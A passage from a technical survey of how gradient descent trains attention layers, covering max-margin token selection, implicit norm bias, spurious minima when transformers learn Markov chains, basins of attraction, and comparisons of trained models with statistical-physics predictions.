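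*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* leaves open whether gradient descent can also make the weights grow in a direction that is not even locally optimal. It rules this out only for a related procedure, which finds the lowest loss at each length within a narrow cone. In the paper's experiments on random data, fewer than 1 per cent of problems produced such exceptions. The competing tokens in those problems usually had nearly equal values, and a thousand iterations may not be enough to separate them.

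### Separate key and query matrices

In a full attention layer, the query depends on the input. If the query is computed from a vector z, token x_t has the attention score x_t·Wz. The SVM problem is then to find the smallest matrix W that makes the selected token's score at least 1 higher than every other token's. The measure of W's size depends on how the model parameterizes W.

If training adjusts the merged matrix W directly, the relevant measure of its size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. If it adjusts K and Q separately, with W = KQᵀ, the relevant measure is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, because that sum is the smallest possible value of ½(‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²) for a given W.

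For example, suppose two matrices both satisfy the constraints, one with singular values 1 and 1 and the other with 1.8 and 0. The merged model favours the first, which has the smaller Frobenius norm (about 1.41 versus 1.8). The model with separate matrices favours the second, which has the smaller nuclear norm (1.8 versus 2) and rank one. Separate matrices thus favour low-rank attention patterns. If both versions reach the globally optimal solution, they select the same tokens in the training data but may attend differently in new sequences.

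Tarzanagh and colleagues proved this difference for the lowest-loss weights of each size. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, confirmed it for gradient flow with the exponential loss e⁻ᵒ. Their theorem requires all non-optimal tokens in a sequence to have equal values. It covers diagonal K and Q, as well as general matrices whose singular vectors line up with the data at the start. They prove that the loss approaches its lowest possible value, but they identify the direction of the weights only by assuming that it converges.

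In experiments by Tarzanagh and colleagues, training with separate K and Q matrices also settled on locally optimal tokens. The product KQᵀ aligned with the nuclear-norm solution for those tokens.

### What extra dimensions do

The planar trap works because B leads A by 1.1 and C by only 1. In high dimensions such differences tend to disappear. Random tokens become nearly orthogonal, so the SVM solution can adjust each lead almost independently. The shortest solution then tends to make every lead exactly 1, so every other token is a neighbour of the selected one. If the selected token is the wrong one, the optimal token is then a neighbour with a higher value, and the wrong choice is no longer locally optimal.

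Tarzanagh and colleagues tested how often gradient descent reaches the globally optimal direction, using 500 random problems for each dimension, each with five sequences of five tokens. The share of runs that reached it approached 100 per cent as the dimension grew, whether the matrices were merged or separate. At low dimensions, the globally optimal direction often has a thin margin or does not exist, and in those cases gradient descent tended towards a locally optimal direction with a wider margin.

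Based on this explanation, they conjecture that gradient descent with a suitable constant step size should converge to the globally optimal direction for almost all datasets that meet two conditions. First, in the globally optimal solution, every other token must be a neighbour of the optimal one. Second, for every other selection of tokens, at least one sequence with a wrong choice must have its optimal token among the neighbours of the chosen one. They expect the first condition to hold for random tokens when the dimension is of order (n + N) log(n + N), which is about 7,700 for 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens if the constant is 1. The second is hard to check directly because even 100 sequences of ten tokens allow 10¹⁰⁰ selections.

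The experiments support the conjecture, but they use random independent tokens, which are a favourable case. Words in real text have correlated vectors, and this correlation lets one token's attention score stay close to the selected token's while a better token's score falls further below.

### Global convergence with rates

Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, allow any number of sequences, where the earlier theorem allowed only one. They fix the value weights, train the merged key–query matrix and use the exponential loss. As before, all non-optimal tokens in a sequence must have the same value. They also require tokens from different sequences to be nearly orthogonal, except for the optimal tokens of sequences with the same label, which must point in similar directions.

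This condition excludes conflicts like the one between (1, 0) and (−2, 1). If a sequence's optimal token loses its lead, the gradient from that sequence restores it, and the other sequences have too little overlap to interfere. In the example with Gaussian tokens, near-orthogonality requires a dimension of order N²n², ignoring logarithmic factors, which is a million for 100 sequences of ten tokens. The initial weights must be small so that attention does not start saturated, but they may point in any direction.

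Under these conditions, ordinary gradient descent converges to the globally optimal direction, but slowly. The gradient shrinks like e^(−g), where g is the optimal token's lead in attention score, so g grows only like log t over time t. Reducing the weight on the other tokens to one in a million requires a lead of about 14, which takes time of order e¹⁴, or about a million.

If every step instead has the same length, as in normalised gradient descent, the length of W grows in proportion to t, and the weight on non-optimal tokens falls exponentially. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the cosine between W and the globally optimal direction is at least 1 − C/t^(3/4). They give the same t^(−3/4) rate for the distance between the two normalised matrices, but the bound supports only a rate of t^(−3/8), because the distance is the square root of 2(1 − cosine).

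Their results extend to the Polyak step size, which multiplies the gradient by

(f − f_min) / (2‖∇f‖²).

The Polyak step rule also lengthens the steps when the gradient is small. It requires f_min, which is easy to calculate here by putting all the weight on the optimal tokens. In synthetic experiments, Polyak steps were faster than normalised gradient descent, which was much faster than ordinary gradient descent. Both adaptive rules also beat stochastic gradient descent in fine-tuning the language model BERT on two text-classification datasets. On image data, however, normalised steps were slower than ordinary ones. A faster step rule also does not correct a wrong direction. In the planar example, normalising the gradient changes how fast p moves along its path but not where the path leads.

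### Training the values too

So far the value of each token has been fixed. If training also updates the output vector v, the ranking of the tokens can change, so a token is "optimal" only relative to the current v.

For this case, Vasudeva and colleagues use sequences of two Gaussian tokens, one longer than the other. The longer token determines the label, so attention should select it. Training starts both sets of weights at zero and uses normalised steps that shrink over time. If the dimension is at least of order N⁴ for N training sequences, the training loss falls at least as fast as exp(−c t^(1/3)) for some constant c. The attention weights approach the globally optimal direction much more slowly. Their cosine similarity to it falls short of 1 by a term of order 1/log t plus a small constant that depends on how late one measures. The other weights, v, attain at least a quarter of the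 largest possible margin between the classes. For only 100 sequences, the dimension must be of order 100 million, so the theorem covers extremely over-parameterised models.

The weights p and v also affect each other's margins. Suppose v classifies a sequence with a larger margin than required. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* shows that, for the lowest-loss weights of each size, p must still rank that sequence's selected token first but need not give it the full lead of 1. Joint training may therefore lead to different weight directions than the fixed-value problem does, even when attention selects the same tokens.

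Joint training also tends to make attention more selective. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) studies a model whose output is a value matrix times a softmax vector. In this model, gradient flow tends to concentrate attention even when more evenly spread weights could produce the same predictions. So concentrated attention in a trained model is weak evidence that the task has a single best token.

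With a nonlinear output network, the best attention may combine several tokens. Tarzanagh and colleagues propose that the weights then have one part that grows without limit and suppresses the unwanted tokens, and a finite part that sets the proportions among the selected ones. They did not prove this description, but in small experiments with a ReLU output, it matched the trained weights with an average correlation above 0.99 in the higher dimensions.

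### Other losses and next-token prediction

More recent papers relax some of these assumptions. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) obtains the same kind of max-margin direction with squared loss, on a task where the layer must find a matching token and copy what goes with it. Squared loss may have a minimum at finite weights, so unlimited weight growth is less certain than in classification. Under some technical assumptions, the key–query weights still grow in proportion to log t, and attention tends to the single correct match.

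*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) trains the token embeddings before it analyses the query vector. It assumes that each sequence contains exactly one relevant token, whose embedding agrees with the label. If gradient flow on the query vector converges in direction, the limit is the max-margin direction that selects the relevant tokens. The result does not rule out that the flow never converges in direction.

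In next-token prediction, the order of preference among tokens can depend on the query. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) describes earlier work in which a directed graph extracted from the training data determines this order. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*. In their data, every token has a fixed partner, and the next token is always the partner of some token in the context. They first train the model to learn the partners from one-token contexts. They then freeze what it has learned and train the merged key–query matrix, starting from zero.

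Their theorem covers many sequences and does not require nearly orthogonal contexts or explicitly equal token values. However, the partner structure partly serves the same purpose as those assumptions, because every wrong token contributes nothing to the correct answer's score. The correct token must also occur at least as often in each context as any other, so it never starts at a disadvantage. With enough training of the partners and small enough steps, the loss approaches the lowest level that the frozen prediction matrix allows.

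The optimiser determines which margin training maximises. Muon takes the matrix of averaged gradients and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1 before each step. It approaches the best margin relative to the largest singular value of W, and the remaining gap is at most of order (1 + log t)/√t. Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, approaches the best margin relative to the Frobenius norm, and the gap is at most of order 1/log t for most of the step-size schedules considered. In ten runs of 20,000 steps on synthetic data, each of the two optimisers came closer to its own predicted margin than the other did. Mirror descent, which measures the size of a step differently, also changes the norm.

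The results of Wu, Yang and colleagues also extend to new contexts. If the model learns in training to score u above v and v above w for a given query, it will score u above w in a context it has never seen, because each attention score depends only on the token and the query. The same property makes the data assumption restrictive. Suppose two training texts end in the same word and both contain "cat" and "dog", but "cat" is the token to attend to in one and "dog" in the other. No key–query matrix can fit both texts, because one requires a higher score for "cat" and the other for "dog". Natural language has many such pairs, and a single layer without position information cannot distinguish them.

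None of these results proves global convergence for an ordinary one-layer transformer whose weights all train together. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) describes the problem as open for attention followed by a feed-forward network, and assumes convergence to a max-margin solution where needed. The many-head theorem of Petit and colleagues doesn't require the equal-value condition, but it covers only key and query weights merged into one matrix. Its proof requires a fixed limit on how fast the gradients change. Separate key and query matrices multiply each other, so their gradients can change arbitrarily fast when the weights are large.

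## Why can next-symbol training stop at overall frequencies?

A complete one-layer transformer can have a spurious local minimum at finite weights, even when all its weights are trained. The clearest proved case is a model that predicts the next symbol in a random sequence of 0s and 1s. At this minimum, it predicts the overall frequency of 1s whatever the sequence.

The sequence is a first-order Markov chain. After a 0, the next symbol is 1 with probability p, and after a 1, it is 0 with probability q, whatever came earlier. In the long run, a fraction π₁ = p/(p + q) of the symbols are 1s and π₀ = q/(p + q) are 0s. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next symbol). It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

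When p = q = 0.9, the sequence switches symbol nine times out of ten, and the best possible loss is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325 nats. Zeros and ones are equally common, so a model that predicts only the overall frequencies always assigns each symbol probability ½, and its loss is log 2 = 0.693 nats. The gap of 0.368 nats is the mutual information between neighbouring symbols, which measures how much knowing the last symbol reduces uncertainty about the next. This mutual information is zero only when p + q = 1, because the symbols are then independent.

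### A minimum that ignores the input

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, proved that this frequency solution can be a local minimum. Their model has one softmax attention head, a ReLU feed-forward network and residual connections, but no normalisation. Let e be the embedding of symbol 1 minus the embedding of symbol 0. The output layer computes a logit by taking the dot product of the final vector with an output vector u and adding a bias b. The sigmoid function σ then converts the logit into the probability that the next symbol is 1.

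Large language models commonly use weight tying, where the input embedding and the output layer share their weights. In this model, weight tying sets u = e. With tied weights and p + q > 1, Makkuva and colleagues construct a spurious local minimum with u = e = 0 and b = log(p/q). The logit is then b for every input, so the model always predicts 1 with probability σ(b) = π₁, the overall frequency of 1s. For every p and q, the same model also has a global minimum at which it predicts the true next-symbol probabilities.

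The value of p + q matters because of the residual connection, which carries the last symbol's vector straight to the output layer. There, a last symbol of 1 adds e·u to the logit. With tied weights, u = e, so this term is e·e, which cannot be negative, and the direct path can only make a 1 more likely after a 1 than after a 0. But if p + q > 1, a 1 is less likely after a 1 (probability 1 − q) than after a 0 (probability p). Near e = 0, growing the embedding therefore raises the loss, unless the feed-forward network is strong enough to reverse the sign.

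The curvature of the loss confirms this. Neighbouring symbols have covariance π₀π₁(1 − p − q), which is −0.2 for p = q = 0.9. When the covariance is negative, the loss at the constructed point curves upward in the directions of e and b. The loss is flat in the remaining directions, because the other weights have no effect on the output while e and u are zero.

If the model has separate vectors e and u, their dot product can be negative. Makkuva and colleagues prove that the bad minimum then becomes a saddle point. Training can leave it by making the two vectors point in opposite directions.

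Experiments support this. With p = 0.5, q = 0.8 and tied weights, the trained output vector had a length of about 0.01 and the final vectors a length of about 4. Together they could change the logit by only about 0.04, compared with a bias of about −0.4, so the model predicted roughly π₁ = 0.385 whatever the input. With separate weights, it learned the correct probabilities. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, where p + q is below 1, both versions learned them. In the tied version, only about 1 per cent of the vector entering the feed-forward network came from attention, and the rest came from the residual connection. This is sensible because nothing before the last symbol helps to predict the next one.

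### Reducing the model to two numbers

A bad minimum matters only if training reaches it. In a follow-up from the same year, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, in *Local to Global*, worked out which starting weights lead there. They noticed that the trained weight matrices were close to rank one and shared a single direction, so they restricted the tied model to weights of that form. Two numbers then describe it. The number e (no longer a vector) is the size of the embedding, and w is the strength of the feed-forward network, whose two matrices are proportional to |w| and w. With attention switched off, the logit after a last symbol x is

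e²(1 + 2w|w|)x + b − e²/2.

Let s = e²(1 + 2w|w|), the logit after a 1 minus the logit after a 0. *Local to Global* sets the bias to its best value at every moment, and the loss then depends on s alone. It is a convex function L(s) with its minimum at

s* = log[(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)],

which is −4.39 for p = q = 0.9 and +4.39 for p = q = 0.1. At s = 0 the model predicts the overall frequencies.

The loss is thus convex in s but not in e and w. Since e² cannot be negative, s has the same sign as 1 + 2w|w|, which changes sign at w = −1/√2 ≈ −0.707. If p + q > 1, s has to be negative, which requires w < −0.707. In that case, a model with w above this threshold cannot do better than e = 0 without first lowering w past it. This gives four sets of stationary points, and Makkuva and colleagues prove that there are no others when p + q ≠ 1.

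| Stationary points | If p + q > 1 | If p + q < 1 | Loss for p = q = 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minima | s = s*, all with w < −0.707 | s = s*, all with w > −0.707 | 0.325 |
| Spurious local minima | e = 0, w > −0.707 | e = 0, w < −0.707 | 0.693 |
| Local maxima | e = 0, w < −0.707 | e = 0, w > −0.707 | 0.693 |
| Saddle | (0, −0.707) | (0, −0.707) | 0.693 |

The spurious minima form a line along which w varies and the loss stays the same. They also exist for p + q < 1, although *Attention with Markov* found them only for p + q > 1. The earlier experiments missed the minima for p + q < 1 because they started from small random weights, close to (0, 0), which is a local minimum if p + q > 1 and a local maximum if p + q < 1.

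With separate embeddings, e² in the reduced formula becomes e·u, which gives s = eu(1 + 2w|w|). For p = q = 0.9 and small e, u and w, the loss is about 0.693 + 0.2eu. The loss falls when e and u have opposite signs and rises when they have the same sign, so (e, u) = (0, 0) is a saddle with downward curvature. Training that starts near this point may still plateau for a while, because the difference between e and u grows only like exp(0.2t).

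### Which starts reach the global minimum

Under gradient flow, the two numbers of the tied model change at the rates

de/dt = −L′(s) · 2e(1 + 2w|w|) and dw/dt = −L′(s) · 4e²|w|.

For p = q = 0.9, L′(0) is 0.2, so if e starts small, it shrinks at a rate of about 0.4e and halves every 1.7 units of time. The rate of change of w contains e², so w hardly moves before training ends at the frequency solution. For p = q = 0.1, L′(0) is −0.2, so e grows at the same relative rate and training reaches the global minimum.

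Larger starts require a further step. Both rates contain the factor L′(s), so dividing one by the other removes it and leaves

2e de = (2w + 1/|w|) dw.

Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

E(e, w) = e² − w² − sign(w) log|w|

never changes during training. *Local to Global* calls it the energy. Each start therefore stays on one curve in the plane of e and w, and it ends where this curve meets a set of stationary points. The curves cannot cross the line w = 0, where the energy is infinite, so w keeps its sign throughout.

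The saddle has energy −(1 + log 2)/2, or about −0.847. The curves through it separate the basins of attraction, which are the regions of starting points that lead to each kind of minimum.

- If p + q > 1, training ends at a spurious minimum from every start with w ≥ 0, and from every start with w between −0.707 and 0 whose energy is below −0.847.
- If p + q < 1, it ends at a spurious minimum only from starts with w < −0.707 and energy below −0.847.

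Apart from starts with e exactly 0 and starts on the separating curves, all others lead to a global minimum. So there is a region that works in both cases, where w is negative and the energy is above −0.847. Written out, the second condition is

e² > w² − log|w| − 0.847.

The starting point (e, w) = (0.5, −1) satisfies this condition and has energy 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. For p = q = 0.9, the end point must have the same energy and satisfy e²(1 − 2w²) = −4.39. Solving the two equations gives (e, w) = (1.09, −1.54), which is a global minimum.

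For p = q = 0.1, the same start has w below −0.707, where s is −0.25, and s has to become positive. As w rises towards −0.707, e shrinks, and training succeeds only if e is still positive when w gets there. The energy gives e² = −0.75 + 0.5 + 0.347 = 0.097 at that point, so e is still 0.31. Once w passes −0.707, e grows again, and training ends at the global minimum near (2.10, −0.006).

A slightly smaller embedding would have failed. The table compares this start with three others.

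| Start (e, w) | Energy | End for p = q = 0.9 | Loss | End for p = q = 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.02) | 3.91 | (0, 0.02) | 0.693 | (1.80, 0.42) | 0.325 |
| (0.5, 1) | −0.75 | (0, 0.92) | 0.693 | (1.03, 1.26) | 0.325 |
| (0.3, −1) | −0.91 | (1.05, −1.57) | 0.325 | (0, −0.89) | 0.693 |
| (0.5, −1) | −0.75 | (1.09, −1.54) | 0.325 | (2.10, −0.006) | 0.325 |

Drawing the starting values from a wider distribution only partly solves the problem. If e and w start as independent standard normal variables, the basins imply that training reaches a global minimum about 38 per cent of the time when p + q > 1 and about 89 per cent of the time when p + q < 1. Within each case, the percentage is the same for every chain, because the basins depend on p and q only through the sign of p + q − 1.

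### The recommended starting weights

Makkuva and colleagues then tested whether the reduced model predicts the behaviour of the full one. They trained the full tied model on a chain with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. When they used the standard initialization, with all weights random and a standard deviation of 0.02, the test loss settled at 0.666 nats, the loss from predicting the chain's overall frequencies. When they instead set every coordinate of the embedding vector to 0.5, every entry of the first feed-forward matrix to 1, and every entry of the second to −1, training reached the best possible loss, 0.619 nats.

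The experiment supports the prediction for p + q > 1. The difference in loss is only 0.047 nats, because knowing the last symbol of this chain helps little in predicting the next. For p = q = 0.9, the same failure would raise the loss by almost eight times as much.

The experiment covers only a case with p + q > 1, so it does not test whether one start works for every chain. The recommended values may also be on a different scale from those in the reduced model, which divides the embedding by √d and the entries of the feed-forward matrices by d, where d is the embedding dimension. If the recommended values are the actual entries of the vector and the matrices, they correspond to e = 0.5√d and w = −d, not to (0.5, −1). For d = 4, the smallest dimension in the published search over settings, that gives (1, −4), with energy −13.6. This start is in the good basin for p + q > 1 but in the bad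 one for p + q < 1. Reproducing (0.5, −1) with d = 4 takes embedding coordinates of 0.25 and matrix entries of 0.25 and −0.25. The reduced model also assumes that the position vectors start at minus half the embedding vector, a condition missing from the recommendation.

A user who knows that p + q < 1 can start from small random weights and needs no special initialization. Using separate input and output embeddings is even simpler, because models with separate embeddings succeeded in the *Attention with Markov* experiments both when p + q < 1 and when p + q > 1.

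### What the reduced model leaves out

The basins are exact for the two-number model, but only experiments support extending them to the full transformer. Makkuva and colleagues trained the full model with d = 8 on sequences of 1,024 symbols, using p = 0.2, q = 0.3 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. The value matrix and the first feed-forward matrix became approximately rank one. When these matrices started at rank one, they stayed close to it, though the training did not force them to. This makes the restriction reasonable, but there is no proof that the full model stays near rank one or that its basins have the same boundaries.

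Training cannot cross the line w = 0 because the reduced model uses one number for both feed-forward matrices. With separate strengths w₁ and w₂, the logit difference would be e²(1 + 2w₁w₂), and w₁w₂ could change sign during training, so some starting points that fail in the reduced model might succeed. Small starting points would still fail if p + q > 1, because e would vanish before w₁w₂ had changed enough.

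*Local to Global* makes another idealisation by assuming that the bias b is always at its best value for the current e and w. In practice, this means training the bias faster than the other weights, and Makkuva and colleagues report that one extra bias step per iteration is usually enough. The analysis also uses the population loss and infinitely small steps.

The most important omission in a theory of transformers is attention itself. Makkuva and colleagues restore it with a third number a, but replace the softmax with linear attention. The logit difference becomes

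s = e²(1 + ae²)(1 + 2w|w|),

and the conserved energy gains a term −2a². They prove that gradient flow always converges to a stationary point of this model. The spurious minima at e = 0 remain, because ae² vanishes there. They do not derive the basins, and they offer only an informal argument that small Gaussian starts end at a spurious minimum when p + q > 1.

This extension gives little evidence about softmax attention. The model codes the two symbols as +½ and −½, and linear attention multiplies each earlier symbol's code by itself. The square is ¼ for both symbols, so attention loses all information about earlier symbols and only rescales the last one. A softmax head would keep some of that information, but in a first-order chain, earlier symbols don't help predict the next one once the last symbol is known. That may be why the full model behaves as the reduced one predicts.

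In the three-number model, the stationary points with 1 + ae² = 0 and 1 + 2w|w| = 0, which had remained unclassified, are saddles. Both factors of s are zero there, so small changes in a and w can make s either positive or negative, and one of those signs lowers the loss.

### Deeper models and longer memory

With two or more layers, the frequency solution seems to delay training without stopping it. *Attention with Markov* reports experiments in which the loss of these models first settled at the entropy of the overall frequencies, then dropped to the best possible value after more iterations. This happened whether or not the weights were tied and whatever the value of p + q. The plateau suggests that the frequency solution is a saddle point in these models, although the paper does not prove this.

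Makkuva and colleagues also tried second-order chains in which the next symbol depends only on the one before last. The model predicted the overall frequencies even for p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, with or without tied weights and at every depth they tried. It learned the correct probabilities when they limited attention to a short enough window of recent symbols. A one-layer model succeeded with a window of 40 symbols but not with one of 100, and deeper models needed shorter windows.

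The window probably helps by making the initial signal for learning much stronger. The residual connection carries the last symbol, which is independent of the next one in these chains, so the useful symbol has to come through attention. Attention is nearly uniform at the start, so the useful symbol gets a weight of only about 0.001 when 1,000 symbols are visible. A window of 40 raises this to 0.025.

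If the signal is weak but not zero, more training should help. In *Transformers on Markov data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) found that models of fixed depth with one head per layer reached a low test loss on higher-order chains when trained long enough. They note that this contradicts previous findings. At least some of the earlier failures were therefore probably long plateaus that looked like local minima because training ended too soon.

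Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explain in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* why such plateaus form at particular levels of the loss. In their task, each symbol depends on the previous n − 1, and every sequence comes from a new chain, so the model has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. A k-gram estimator counts which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the last k − 1 symbols. For k = 1, it counts only overall frequencies.

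The argument starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy, which for each weight is the average over sequences of the prediction error multiplied by the sensitivity of the model's log-probabilities to that weight. Suppose the sensitivity depends only on the chain and the last k − 1 symbols, and the model's predictions are correct given those symbols. Individual predictions can still be wrong, because longer histories may contain useful information. But among sequences that share the same chain and the same last k − 1 symbols, the errors average to zero and the sensitivity is constant. Each such group therefore contributes zero to the gradient, so the whole gradient is zero.

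The frequency solution of the binary model meets this condition with no symbols. At e = 0, the derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to e and w are zero, and the derivative with respect to the bias is the same for every input. The condition shows only that a point is stationary. Whether training can leave that point depends on the curvature, which in the binary model depends on whether the weights are tied and on p + q.

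Varre and colleagues construct weights for each k-gram estimator with k < n in a simplified two-layer attention model. The gradient at these weights tends to zero as the sequence length and the weights go to infinity, so at finite values these points are only nearly stationary. In an experiment with n = 4, the test loss paused near the losses of the shorter estimators, including the one that uses only overall frequencies, before each drop to the next level.

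A single-layer model can also leave the frequency solution through attention. *Focus and Dilution* analyses a softmax layer with separate input and output embeddings and no residual connection, so the last token can affect the prediction only by changing where attention goes. In its data, the next token repeats the current one with probability λ and is otherwise drawn at random from the overall frequencies. One token is common, and all the others are equally rare. The embeddings grow first, until the model predicts the overall frequencies. This point is a saddle, and the model can leave it only through growth in the query and key weights, which are still close to zero. These weights grow exponentially at a rate proportional to λ, so the plateau lasts longer when the last token carries less information about the next one.

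Attention first moves towards the most common token, whatever the last token is. In an experiment with four tokens whose frequencies were 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, this happened between steps 350 and 550. Afterwards, the rare tokens attended less to the most common token, and the model began to distinguish it from the rest.

Training can then stall again. If the rare tokens have exactly equal frequencies, the model may reach a point that treats them alike, where nothing in the linearised equations separates them. For three tokens, *Focus and Dilution* shows that a small difference δ between the two rare frequencies creates an escape direction with a growth rate proportional to δ. The model therefore takes longer to learn the rare tokens separately when their frequencies are closer.

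## How often do experiments get stuck, and where?

Proofs show that bad solutions exist, such as locally optimal directions and the frequency minimum for Markov chains, but they don't show how often training ends at one. Measuring that requires knowing the lowest possible loss. For a few simplified attention models, physicists have calculated the properties of the global minimum and compared them with those of trained models. Training from a random start usually agrees with the calculation. The known exceptions involve weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights) or a task with two competing attention patterns.

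### Finding one hidden token

In single-location regression, the answer depends on one token, whose position changes from sequence to sequence. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) use tokens with D Gaussian entries and define two hidden directions, k* and v*. The label is the relevant token's projection onto v*, while the projections onto k* help identify which token is relevant. In the "spiked" version, the relevant token's projection onto k* is on average √ν higher than the others', where ν is the signal strength. In the "maximum-correlation" version at infinite signal strength, the relevant token is the one with the largest projection onto k*.

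The model has two trainable vectors, k and v. It scores each token by its projection onto k, applies the softmax to the scores, and uses the resulting weights to average the tokens' projections onto v. With unlimited data, the best v is v* and the best k is a multiple of k*.

Duranthon and colleagues calculated the test error at the global minimum of the regularised training loss, in the limit where the number of training sequences, N, grows in proportion to D. They used the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They then trained the model from random weights, with three tokens per sequence and ND = 10⁸, and its test error matched the prediction for most settings. This is indirect evidence that training reached the global minimum, because another solution could have a similar test error. In the main comparison they also tuned the regularisation for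 low test error, which may have excluded settings where training fails.

The clearest failure came from the maximum-correlation version at infinite signal strength, with both regularisation constants set to 0.03. The test error from random starts did not match the prediction. Starting from k = k* and v = v* gave a much lower training loss and agreed with the theory, so the random starts had ended at a suboptimal solution. Duranthon and colleagues associate such failures with low signal and low regularisation, but this case shows that they can also occur when the signal is strong. They also found a mismatch in the spiked version at ν = 1, which they suspect comes from the replica calculation or its numerical solution.

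These experiments used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from past gradients, so they do not give a failure rate for plain gradient descent. A high test error also does not always mean that training got trapped. In the noiseless task, for a range of N/D above 1, even the best known first-order algorithms cannot reach the lowest test error that the data make possible.

There can also be a bad minimum that random starts do not reach. With ten tokens per sequence, the population loss has a second minimum where k points along v* and v points along k*. In the spiked version, this swap still partly works because attention rises with the answer itself and the relevant token's value tends to be positive, but the error is higher than at the correct minimum. In high dimensions, a random k is almost orthogonal to v*, and a random v is almost orthogonal to k*. Gradient flow preserves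 exact orthogonality, and in simulations of at least twenty slightly perturbed starts, every run ended with k along k* and v along v*.

Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, made a similar comparison for a layer with many more trainable weights. One matrix W supplies both the queries and the keys, and the value matrix is the identity. A layer of the same form, with noise added to its attention scores, generates the labels. With D = 100 and two tokens per sequence, training with Adam matched the predictions for both the test error and the training loss. The training loss is the more direct check, since a run stuck at a worse solution would have ended with a higher loss than predicted. This evidence is numerical, and no theorem explains why Adam avoids worse solutions here.

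### Attending by position or by content

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, study a task that allows both positional and semantic attention. Each sequence has two Gaussian tokens. A share ω of the target output comes from a fixed pattern, in which each position takes 0.6 of its own token and 0.4 of the other, and the rest comes from attention based on the tokens' contents, through a hidden vector q*. The model is a softmax layer with fixed position vectors p and −p and one trainable vector q, which supplies both queries and keys.

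In the positional solution, q overlaps with p but not with q*. If we ignore the tokens' contents, the first position has projection c onto q and the second has −c. Each token scores c² with itself and −c² with the other, so its softmax weight on itself is σ(2c²). When c² = 0.2, this weight is 0.6, as in the fixed pattern. In the semantic solution, q overlaps with q* but not with p, so the attention depends on the tokens' contents.

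The semantic solution has the lower training loss when the number of training sequences per dimension exceeds a threshold, which rises with ω. Below the threshold, the positional solution has the lower loss, probably because the fixed pattern is the same in every sequence, while the semantic solution requires estimating all D entries of q*.

The threshold determines which solution is best, but not which one training finds. Cui and colleagues ran gradient descent with D = 1,000 from two starting points, p and q*, and reached the corresponding solutions. Starting at q* requires knowing the answer in advance. From random starting points, training could reach either solution or get stuck at a different one. For ω = 0.3, the training losses of the two solutions differ by about 0.001 or less over most of the range studied, so the difference is easy to miss on a loss curve. Even so, with enough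 data, semantic attention has a lower test error than the best fixed mixing pattern, which positional attention cannot beat.

Different minima can be equally good. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often each letter occurs in a sequence, so that ABBCAB becomes 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3. The model has one attention layer and a feed-forward network. To obtain two different mechanisms, they froze some weights at zero so that attention could use only positions in one case and only letters in the other. They then unfroze the weights, added a little noise and trained for another 100 passes through the data.

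Both the semantic and the positional mechanism survived, and both reached about 99.9 per cent accuracy. In the semantic solution, identical letters attend more strongly to each other. In the positional solution, a token in a ten-letter example puts a weight of about 0.42 on itself and 0.065 on every other position, whatever the letters are. If its letter occurs m times, the output contains about 0.42 + 0.065(m − 1) of that letter's vector, and the feed-forward network can compute m from this amount. The weights moved very little after they were released, which suggests two separate minima, although a short run cannot exclude a slow path out of either region. A model that settles on an unexpected mechanism is therefore not necessarily trapped at a worse loss.

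### Telling a trap from a delay

A local minimum traps training, while a saddle usually only delays it, and the curvature of the loss can distinguish the two. Near a stationary point, the loss is approximately

f₀ + ½ Σ λᵢuᵢ²,

where the uᵢ are distances along perpendicular directions and the λᵢ are the curvatures, the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives. Under gradient flow, uᵢ changes in proportion to exp(−λᵢt). If every λᵢ is positive, all small displacements shrink and the point is a local minimum. If any λᵢ is negative, that displacement grows and the point is a saddle or a maximum. Zero curvatures leave the question open, since y⁴ has a minimum at zero and −y⁴ a maximum, and both have zero curvature there.

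*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) extends single-location regression to several heads. The layer outputs the plain average of its heads' outputs, and this has to match the whole relevant token, which is shifted along hidden directions by amounts that vary between sequences. Heads that start exactly identical receive identical gradients, so they can never separate, but random starting weights make them slightly different.

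Take two heads and one hidden direction, along which the shift is equally likely to be positive or negative and has variance 1. Let m₁ and m₂ be the heads' alignments with this direction, and write u = (m₁ + m₂)/2 and w = (m₁ − m₂)/2. For sequences of ten tokens, expanding the softmax to second order around zero weights gives a loss of

0.9 + 0.027u² − 0.072w².

The gradient is zero at u = w = 0, but this point is a saddle. Moving both heads the same way raises the loss, because it helps with one sign of the shift and hurts with the other. Moving them in opposite ways lowers the loss, because each head can then handle one sign. As a result, w grows like exp(0.072t). In D dimensions, w starts at order 1/√D. At this rate, growing from 0.01 to 1 takes about 64 units of time for D = 10,000, and reaching 1 takes about 128 for D = 100 million.

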